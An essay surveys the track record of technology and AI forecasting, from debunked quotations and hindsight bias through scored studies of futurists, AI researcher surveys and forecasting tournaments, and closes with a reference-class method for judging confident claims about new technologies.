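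Simon did make his best-known prediction, writing in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser notes that the sentence comes from a passage about how companies would divide work between people and machines. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earthmoving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

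The context doesn't make the prediction correct, though, because people can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. Suppose a machine does a bookkeeper's work 100 times as fast as a person and a digger driver's work twice as fast. While such machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them all for bookkeeping and leave the digging to people. Simon began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically." Reading both shows that he didn't expect machines to take everyone's job by 1980, but he still said they would be able to do the work by then, and they weren't.

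Minsky probably never made the forecast that people most often quote against him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Minsky expected, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being." Minsky denied it at once and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald." It claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months by itself, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

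Minsky's own account of his views is not entirely reliable either. He later said he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take from four to 400 years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky expressing that view before 1981, and the 1967 prediction that a generation would be enough is in Minsky's own book.

Kevin Maney of USA Today, who wrote a book about Watson, checked about half a dozen famous technology quotations, including the one about five computers, and found only one genuine (Bott, 2005, *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*). The share of fakes among all famous predictions may be lower, because people who write about false quotations naturally start with the suspicious ones.

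### Failed dismissals as evidence

Some writers use failed dismissals to make a serious argument. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, people should doubt that it is coming but not "bet our lives against it." Yudkowsky had argued something similar in an essay about whether anyone would get clear warning of artificial general intelligence. Both relied on the same three stories. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agreed with much of what they concluded but thought the stories were weaker evidence than they seemed:

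| Forecaster | The story | The complication |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Rutherford, physicist | In 1933 he called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine." The next morning Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. | The remark had irritated Szilard into looking for a way to do it. The exact timing is uncertain, and Rutherford may have been trying to hide a possible weapon. |
| Enrico Fermi, physicist | In 1939 he called a chain reaction a "remote possibility." By the end of 1942 he was running the first nuclear reactor. | When someone asked what he meant, Fermi said "ten percent." |
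| Wilbur Wright, inventor | In 1901 he told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. | The only source is a speech Wright gave in 1908. He may have been venting his frustration in 1901, or improving the story later. |

Ord had noted most of these complications in his own footnotes, and Aird asked how much they weakened the argument. If Fermi gave a 10 percent chance to each of ten events and one of them happened, he was perfectly calibrated, and the chain reaction might have been that one. Nobody can tell without seeing more of Fermi's forecasts, selected in a way that does not favor his mistakes.

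Aird also looked into what Ord called the "staggering list" of scientists who had thought airplanes were impossible or decades away. He searched for the first and last quotations on a list Yudkowsky had linked to. The first seemed genuine, but he found the last only on pages that gave no source.

Aird's more important objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky did not choose their cases at random. They probably looked for failures or already knew of some. Aird argues in a footnote that four failures found this way would be about as likely to turn up whether experts were right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time.

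Suppose experts have made 10,000 dismissals of new technologies. If 99 percent were right, 100 were still wrong, and if only 1 percent were right, 9,900 were wrong. A writer who needs four failures can find them in either case. But four dismissals picked at random would all be wrong about 96 percent of the time if experts were right 1 percent of the time, and only once in 100 million times if they were right 99 percent of the time.

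Commenters on Aird's post disagreed with him on several points. One thought the Szilard story made Ord's case stronger, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his own skepticism to inspire the discovery. Aird conceded that he might have been wrong about this. The commenter seems right, because the reason Rutherford was wrong matters little to anyone who relied on his opinion.

Another commenter wrote that it does not matter whether an expert is wrong or just unclear if the public hears "remote" either way. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as someone asked Fermi in 1939. Fermi's answer of 10 percent changed the conversation, and the physicist Isidor Rabi objected that nobody should call a 10 percent chance of dying remote.

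A third complained that a critic can excuse almost any failed prediction as private, badly worded or not really meant. Aird thought this a good point, and it applies equally to the quotations above. Olsen's defenders have an explanation for his remark, but few people ask whether a correct dismissal was only luck. Deciding what counts as a prediction before looking at the outcomes avoids this problem.

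Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological advances, gave the most useful reply. He argued that handpicked examples can be informative if they come from a small set of known size. If there have been only 100 really important technologies, and nuclear weapons and airplanes took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2 percent of them did.

But Kokotajlo and Aird were answering different questions. In the example of the 1,000 dismissals, 50 of the dismissed inventions succeeded. Suppose another 50 inventions succeeded that no expert had dismissed. Experts would then have dismissed half of all successful inventions, although only 5 percent of their dismissals were wrong. The 50 percent figure is useful for predicting whether the next great invention will come as a surprise, and the 5 percent figure for judging whether an expert is wrong to dismiss a particular invention.

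Even the lower figure is enough to support Ord's practical advice. A 5 percent chance that a dangerous technology will arrive despite experts' doubts is a good reason to prepare for it, as Rabi saw, though it gives little reason to believe someone who promises an invention that experts have dismissed.

### Why old mistakes look obvious

Famous mistakes also seem more foolish than they were because people judge them knowing what happened next, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) describes an experiment in which volunteers read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account and estimated the probability of each ending. Fischhoff told each of the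 other groups that a different one of the four endings had happened.

People who did not know the ending gave a British victory a chance of about 34 percent. Those told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent. False endings had much the same effect, so people were not simply working out the truth from the account. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked volunteers to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but they still rated the ending they had read as more likely than people who really didn't know it did.

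Hindsight also changes how people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Later they asked the same students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. This is good evidence that people unconsciously improve their memories of past predictions, which is half of Mullany's explanation of why they trust the hype cycle.

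Like Fischhoff's volunteers, people who now read that an executive in 1977 saw no need for home computers have trouble setting aside what they know happened next. People who admire a past skeptic have the same problem. Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of AI impressive, but he wrote that he would never know what it was like to read them without knowing how the next 50 years turned out.

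Snopes suggests that people also enjoy these quotations because they make successful people seem lucky rather than clever. Such readers are partly right, but a forecaster's spectacular successes can be a better sign of luck than the mistakes.

### When a great call is a bad sign

Forecasters who correctly predict a surprising success often become famous for it. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that such a prediction may be a sign of poor judgment. They reason that because extreme outcomes are rare, promising signs are usually misleading, so a forecaster who considers all the evidence will seldom predict an extreme outcome. Forecasters who overreact to promising signs predict such outcomes much more often, so they make most of the correct predictions as well as most of the wrong ones.

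In an invented example, 2 of 100 new products will become huge hits. Before launch, 11 look promising, but only 1 of those will be a hit and the other 10 will flop. A careful forecaster knows that only about one promising product in 11 becomes a hit, so she gives each of the 11 a 9 percent chance and each of the others about 1 percent. An impulsive forecaster announces that all 11 will certainly be hits and that none of the others will.

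| | Careful | Impulsive |
|---|---|---|
| Hits announced in advance | 0 | 1 |
| Flops announced as hits | 0 | 10 |
| Brier score over all 100 products | 0.019 | 0.11 |

The impulsive forecaster's score is nearly six times as bad as the careful forecaster's. But a journalist looking to interview someone who predicted the hit will find only him, because the careful forecaster thought the product would probably fail.

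The result depends on how weak the signs of success are. If nine out of ten promising products became hits, careful forecasters would predict success for them too, and a correct prediction would not be evidence of poor judgment. The signs for new technologies seem closer to weak, since early enthusiasm and growth are such poor predictors of how far a product will spread.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on forecasts of figures such as interest rates and inflation that economists made in the Wall Street Journal. They called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were worse forecasters overall, and the one with the most correct extreme predictions had the worst record. Those who stayed close to the conventional view did best, according to Denrell (2013),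 in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Yet observers regarded people whose unconventional predictions had come true once or twice as the real sages.

The Wall Street Journal data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and a writer on Daily Speculations, a blog about financial markets, asked why the study used three old years and an unfamiliar measure of accuracy. The complaint is fair, because three years may contain only a few surprises, and the ranking could depend on which ones occurred. The experiments and the mathematical model make it less likely that the whole result is due to chance, but longer records would be better evidence than either.

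NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's concern that organizations may give forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks" and promote overconfident managers. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that Denrell extends the argument to entrepreneurs held up as role models. The evidence is weaker for entrepreneurs. An economist cannot change the inflation rate by predicting it, but a founder who is sure that a product will succeed may work harder on it and attract more money, making success more likely. Many founders of failed companies were just as sure, though.

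People find it hard to allow for this even when they know about it. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants bet on whether a company founded by a college graduate or one founded by a dropout would do better. Some had first seen only successful companies founded by graduates, and others only successful companies founded by dropouts. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout. Every example was true, and the participants acknowledged that the selection was biased. Most were still at least moderately confident in their bets, and many explained why the kind of founder they had bet on would succeed.

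## How accurate technology forecasts have been when scored as a set

Few people have collected predictions first and judged them afterward, which takes far more work than compiling famous mistakes. Mullany's review of Gartner's old charts came close. In 2022 two writers published scored collections of long-range predictions and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether anyone can predict decades ahead. Forecasts of AI progress have clearer records because researchers have asked for numbers and dates. In recent years those forecasts have mostly been too low.

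### Three science fiction writers

Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein are useful test cases because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Holden Karnofsky chose them for *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by searching online for the "Big Three" of science fiction, with only a brief look at their predictions. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to answer people who think all such long-range claims are worthless.

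The research firm Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology, partly with software and partly by hand. Contractors helped to mark each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky counted only those that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate, leaving out the ambiguous | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
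|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive, Heinlein's bad, and Clarke's in between, and concluded that the three had done about as well as a thoughtful person might at something they had not specialized in. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, but also that ground vehicles would float a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would invent time travel.

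Overall, 44 percent of the predictions Arb could judge came true. Counting the ambiguous ones as wrong lowers the figure to 37 percent, and counting them as right raises it to 52 percent. The larger weakness is that most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. Arb could judge 18 of those, and 11 came true. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to prove much.

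Hindsight may also have biased the difficulty ratings. Scorers guessed how far each prediction had departed from conventional wisdom when the author made it, and they already knew how it had turned out. Correct predictions could therefore have seemed obvious and incorrect ones wild. That would lower the hit rate on "difficult" predictions, so Asimov and Clarke may have done better on them than the table suggests.

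### Futurists graded on what they wrote

Dan Luu, a programmer, published a harsher assessment that September. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people by how accurate they seemed, and graded their predictions as written. Only three had made enough checkable predictions to earn a percentage. Ray Kurzweil got 7 percent right, Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, had mostly made predictions that were too vague to score or were about dates that had not yet arrived. Luu considered even these grades generous, because they included predictions that came true for reasons the futurist had not foreseen.

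Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on the scorer. Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86 percent of the time. Luu scored the Wikipedia list that a supporter had cited to back that claim and got 7 percent. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In these, the predictions about 2009 were true about as often as they were false, but false predictions about 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

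Luu blames Kurzweil's errors on his habit of assuming that growth would continue and speed up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and within ten years would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual increase at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long anyone can live. People made the same mistake about internet traffic, but Kurzweil also started from a figure that was too high.

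A poor hit rate doesn't necessarily hurt a futurist's reputation. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right has 20 successes to advertise, and hardly anyone will look up the other 480.

For contrast, Luu looked at people who had done better, but chose them from memory and admits that this may have biased the comparison. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the following five to ten years, and got about half right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets, though he mostly bet against other people's unrealistic claims. He won by a month when he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020. His record shows good judgment about which bets to accept, but it doesn't show that he could have predicted the next important technology.

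Luu concluded that the accurate predictors knew their subjects in detail and criticized their own past errors, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. Knowledge alone did not guarantee accuracy. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had excellent information about the computer industry and still said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share.

### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

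Part of the gap between 44 percent and 7 percent comes from which forecasters were scored. Luu's subjects became known for predicting the future, and the public may reward bold predictions more than accurate ones. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein could sell books without making accurate or even bold predictions about real technology.

Scores also depend on how strictly the predictions are graded. Yegge's nine predictions scored 4.5 (50 percent) when Luu graded them as written, and between 7 and 8 (around 80 percent) when Luu gave credit for getting the general direction right, as people often do with futurists. Arb's scorers may have been more lenient than Luu, and Karnofsky did not always agree with their decisions. Nobody seems to have scored one large set both ways, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the scoring rule.

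Karnofsky and Luu also had different standards for success. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good hit rate. He argues that people should take claims about advanced AI seriously even if they are only as reliable as Asimov's harder predictions, or perhaps even as poor as Heinlein's, because so much is at stake. Luu wanted to know which prediction methods deserve trust. A 40 percent chance of an enormous change justifies preparing for it, but not announcing that it is coming.

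In *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they expected by the end of the century. In a 2002 paper, Albright judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener meant to express 90 to 95 percent confidence, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that people can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to be right.

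The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on a forecaster's confidence as well as the choice of innovations. Someone who gave every item on the list a 90 percent chance would score 0.45, while someone who gave every item on the same list a 45 percent chance would score 0.25.

Karnofsky is right that a hit rate near one half on difficult predictions has some value. But Luu's sample more closely resembles the people whose forecasts reach the public, and their record is discouraging under any of the outside assessments. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere also favors Luu's study, calling it more thorough and describing Karnofsky's reading as spin.

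### How little the long-range record can settle

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both searched for systematic evidence on futurists' accuracy, found little, and concluded mainly that the record is hard to judge. Muehlhauser's 2019 survey included two other papers, which found overall accuracy rates of 76 percent and 37 percent. Karnofsky thought both numbers were difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the predictions were.

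A hit rate can mislead when the difficulty of the predictions is unknown. Someone who predicts that each of 100 popular products will still be on sale next year might be right 95 times without any skill. Someone who picks 100 obscure prototypes and sees ten become household products has a hit rate of only 10 percent, but that is an impressive record if just one prototype in a thousand normally succeeds, because it is 100 times the normal rate.

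Few old forecasts included probabilities, which would make them easier to score, and the people with the best modern records have not been forecasting for long. Sempere notes that the research program that made superforecasters well known began only in 2010. In Tetlock's earlier research, "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out." He also wrote that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

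In a later study, experts who forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere says "isn't terrible." But when an event happens in only 8 percent of cases, someone who forecasts 8 percent every time also scores about 0.07. The result shows that some things are predictable over 25 years, perhaps mainly because they rarely change. It is weak evidence about new technologies, which matter because they do change things.

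### A survey of AI researchers, scored twice

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked leading machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. The 352 who replied estimated the years by which each task would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) scored their median answers.

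Levermore corrected his published Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21 after readers' comments changed his verdict on two tasks. He decided that AI had not beaten the best human StarCraft players, which he had originally counted as done. This didn't affect the score, because the researchers' forecast was 50 percent, which scores 0.25 either way. He also decided that AI could now explain its choice of moves in a computer game. The researchers' forecast for that was 10 percent, so the squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, this added 0.025 to the score.

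The correction removes the researchers' apparent small lead over the base rate, since forecasting 31 percent for every task would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers were still close on the total, expecting about nine of the tasks to be done by early 2023, when Levermore counted ten. They would have scored 0.26 or worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

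Question wording affected the answers. When researchers were asked how many years it would take for AI to have a 50 percent chance of producing a top-forty song, their median answer was ten. They said 27.5 percent when asked for the chance of this happening within ten years. Levermore scored only the first form of the question, because the dates in the second had not yet passed.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and 740 researchers, and the forecasts were much worse. Scott Alexander found in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nine of the tasks had happened earlier than the new panel's median forecast and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the panel's 90 percent confidence range. Some had already happened before the survey. A program beat top professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three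 months after the survey and completed five more tasks, which the panel had thought were four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that the researchers were not really thinking about dates. Someone who considers a task hard but possible may say "about six years" whenever asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if the researchers had kept to fixed dates, and moved six years if they had always given the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was accurate partly because six years happened to be about right at the time.

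Even the 2016 panel was far too cautious about mathematics. Its median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals was 2066. The 2022 panel's median was 2037, but in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that several independent proof-checking programs accepted.

### Tournaments on AI progress

Tournament forecasters know their predictions will be scored, and they often compete for prizes. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one crowd prediction. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

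Most of these questions had numerical answers, such as the best score on a test, so Prieto used the log score, which is higher when forecasters put more probability near the true answer. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible range earns zero. The crowd scored above zero on about 70 percent of the questions. Its average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. Questions about AI may be harder, or they may have attracted less careful forecasters.

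Across all 69 questions, the crowd's forecasts showed no bias toward fast or slow progress, but only because opposite errors canceled out. The crowd underestimated AI's scores on standard tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that the questions about computing and papers measured AI progress well, since one of them tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

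The Forecasting Research Institute found the same split between fields when it scored its 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including three about AI's scores on mathematics problems, exam questions and reading comprehension. The superforecasters had given the scores AI reached probabilities of 9, 7 and 20 percent. Experts in the field did better but were still too cautious, at 21, 25 and 44 percent. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

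In a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, forecasters also underestimated AI test scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters missed by the widest margin. The machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

The most accurate forecasts came from people who expected AI to progress quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, scored a survey of 421 people who had forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025. Most had joined through a newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

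| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
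| Americans who call computers and technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The revenue error surprised Epoch AI most, because these forecasters were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure several months out of date. They also overestimated public concern about AI, assuming that other people would soon worry about it as much as they did.

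Forecasts made in 2026 show a similar pattern. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left in the year.

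Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey but still underestimated AI progress the following year. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), reports that a January forecast about software tasks already seemed too conservative by early March. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, but revisited that forecast within months, when AI began to prove dozens of theorems.

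### The studies compared

| Forecasts | Sample | Result | Direction of the errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, 30 years or more ahead | Predictions in a third of their nonfiction | 44% correct | Too bold, especially about space | Most had no date |
| Kahn and Wiener, to the year 2000 | Their list of 100 innovations | About 45% correct | Too confident | No agreed measure of difficulty |
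| Futurists on Wikipedia's list | Three with enough checkable predictions | 3% to 10% correct | Too bold | One strict scorer |
| AI researchers in 2016, about six years ahead | All 32 tasks | Brier score 0.21, same as the base rate | Balanced by 2023, later too cautious about mathematics | The scorer had to judge which tasks AI could do |
| AI researchers in 2022 | The same tasks | Nine early, none late | Too cautious | Some tasks were already done |
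| Metaculus crowd on AI | 69 of 111 questions | Better than an even spread on about 70% | Too low on tests, too high on computing and papers | Other questions still open |
| Experts and superforecasters in 2022 | 38 of 172 questions | Individuals no better than simple rules | Too low on AI, too high on clean energy | Only the earliest questions |
| 421 AI followers, one year ahead | One survey | Close on most tests | Too low on revenue, too high on public concern | Volunteers with similar views |

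Whether forecasts were too high or too low depended more on the field than on any general tendency toward hype or caution. In the tournaments, forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, which a few laboratories can raise by themselves. They overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, which need factories and customers as well as working technology. One possible explanation is that forecasters give too little weight to the difference between making something work and getting people to build and buy it. AI revenue doesn't fit that explanation, since customers bought far more than the forecasters expected.

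In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did far better than members of the public, but no better than a program that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of all the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change program, but it did not beat the one that continued the trend.

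That is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Sempere warns that predicting no change works well until something changes. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 67 percent chance that it won't happen in 20 years. In that case, a forecaster who said zero every year would score better than one who said 2 percent, despite being wrong about the risk.

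Extrapolating a trend works when the forecaster has measured it and doesn't look too far ahead. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), Miles Brundage evaluated a year of his predictions about AI and got a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than chance. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he had numbers to extrapolate, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that an area was "hot." Kurzweil also extrapolated, but from selected figures and over decades.

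The evidence on whether forecasts get less accurate over longer horizons is mixed. Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over 20 years than over 10, and Tetlock's experts did worse the further ahead they looked. But Prieto found no clear difference between questions that took less than a year to settle and those that took about two. The science fiction writers' 44 percent over 30 years or more can't be compared with any of these results because each writer chose what to predict.

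Accuracy on short-range questions could in principle show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this in its own tournament and found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and how likely they thought various global catastrophes were by 2100. The next group of questions will be settled in 2030.

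## How to judge a confident claim about a new technology

The scored records do not identify anyone whose long-range technology forecasts deserve trust on reputation alone. Someone who hears that a new product is the future therefore has to work out a probability, which takes six steps:

1. Write a resolvable claim, with a measure, a threshold and a date.
2. Pick a reference class without regard to how its members turned out.
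3. Find the base rate in that class.
4. Adjust it for evidence about this particular technology.
5. Give a range of dates instead of a single year.
6. Record the forecast and the reasons for it, and score it when the date arrives.

Choosing the class and deciding how far to adjust take the most judgment.

### Starting from comparable cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

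*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) uses the story to illustrate two ways to forecast, which Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo called the inside view and the outside view. People taking the inside view work forward from the details of their own plan, while those taking the outside view ask what happened to others who tried something similar. The expert already had the information for an outside view, but nobody thought to use it until the question came up.

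Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a method called reference class forecasting. A planner finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed and compares the new project with them. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), this means moving the planner's best guess toward the average of the class and widening the range of uncertainty to match the class. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that planners first used the method in 2004 and that governments and companies in Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and elsewhere have since adopted it. The paper also says the method beats conventional forecasting, but that claim comes from people who developed and promoted it. It is plausible for railways and roads, which are numerous and have budgets on record, but nobody keeps a comparable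 register of new technologies.

The better such guesses have predicted past results, the further a forecaster should move from the average for comparable products toward the promoter's guess. Suppose a promoter expects a product to reach a million users in 4 years, and comparable products that got there took 12 years on average. If the correlation between past guesses and results was 0.3, the estimate becomes 12 + 0.3 × (4 − 12), or 9.6 years. If the correlation was zero, the estimate would stay at 12. The forecaster still has to allow for the chance that the product never reaches a million users, just as 40 percent of curriculum teams gave up.

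A forecaster will usually think of reasons why this case is special. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) advises road planners to adjust a forecast drawn from similar past projects only when the evidence is strong, since adjustments can bring back the bias that the method is meant to remove. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that an unbiased estimate of risks based on a project's own details should either match the forecast from past projects or come with very clear evidence for the difference.

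### When reference classes disagree

Choosing the class "involves both art and science," according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). A planner with an ordinary rail line can easily find others like it, but a new technology usually belongs to several classes at once. Take an invented kitchen robot that costs $4,000, and the claim that it will be in a tenth of homes within 15 years:

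| Reference class | Cases | Reached a tenth of homes in 15 years | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen appliances | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| Household products that cost over $3,000 | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| Home robots | 25 | 2 | 8% |

A promoter will prefer the first row and a skeptic the last, without either being dishonest. Besides choosing the classes before counting, the forecaster can draw the cases from a list made before the results were in, as Gill did with the 1987 catalog of expert systems. Averaging the three rows gives about 20 percent, a reasonable starting point if no class is clearly best. The spread from 8 to 35 percent is also worth reporting because it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of class. Small classes add further uncertainty, since two successes in 25 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 26 percent.

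The outside view can also fail to predict outcomes without precedent. This seldom matters for a road project, but it matters more for technology, where the most important inventions are often the least like anything before them. A forecaster should therefore be reluctant to give an unprecedented outcome a probability of zero.

### Steps in a chain and routes to a goal

There are few base rates for a claim as grand as "this machine will reshape cities," but a forecaster can break it into steps. Suppose the machine has a 0.9 chance of working. If it works, it has a 0.5 chance of becoming affordable. If it is affordable, there is a 0.3 chance that a large share of city residents will use it, and if they do, a 0.3 chance that cities will rebuild their streets around it. The chance of all four happening is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 4 percent.

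When a forecast is split into steps, the probability of each step should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Cities are very unlikely to rebuild for a machine that nobody rides, but the probability that they rebuild should be estimated as if a large share of residents already rode one. People who forget this multiply several probabilities that are each too low. A skeptic can also lower any forecast by adding steps. Ten steps at 0.8 each give a combined probability of 11 percent, and few people who assign 0.8 to a minor step check whether it is a separate obstacle.

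Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that people who dismiss a technology often mistake one path for the only path. Balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all got people into the air without copying a bird's wing. A critic could have been right that the Wright brothers' methods would never produce birdlike flight and still wrong about human flight. Branwen also gives the example of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. A critic assigns 10 percent to dying in a hospital, 10 percent to quick preservation, 10 percent to the storage company's survival and so on, and concludes that the chance of revival is practically zero. But someone who dies elsewhere can still be preserved, and the bodies may stay frozen even if the company goes bankrupt.

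For example, if there are five independent routes to a goal and each has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 41 percent.

How to estimate the probability of a claim depends on its wording. If it names a particular machine, company or design, as in "The Segway will change how people get around cities," only one path counts, so the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If it names only a goal, as in "Many people will make short city trips on small electric vehicles," any path will do, so the forecaster combines the probabilities of the different routes. Shared scooters made the second claim true in some cities. Most real claims are mixed, with a few unavoidable steps and several ways to get past each one.

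The 41 percent also assumes that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. In each row below, any single route still has a 10 percent chance:

| What the five routes have in common | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| A requirement with a 50% chance; each route then has a 20% chance | 34% |
| A requirement with a 12.5% chance; each route then has an 80% chance | 12% |

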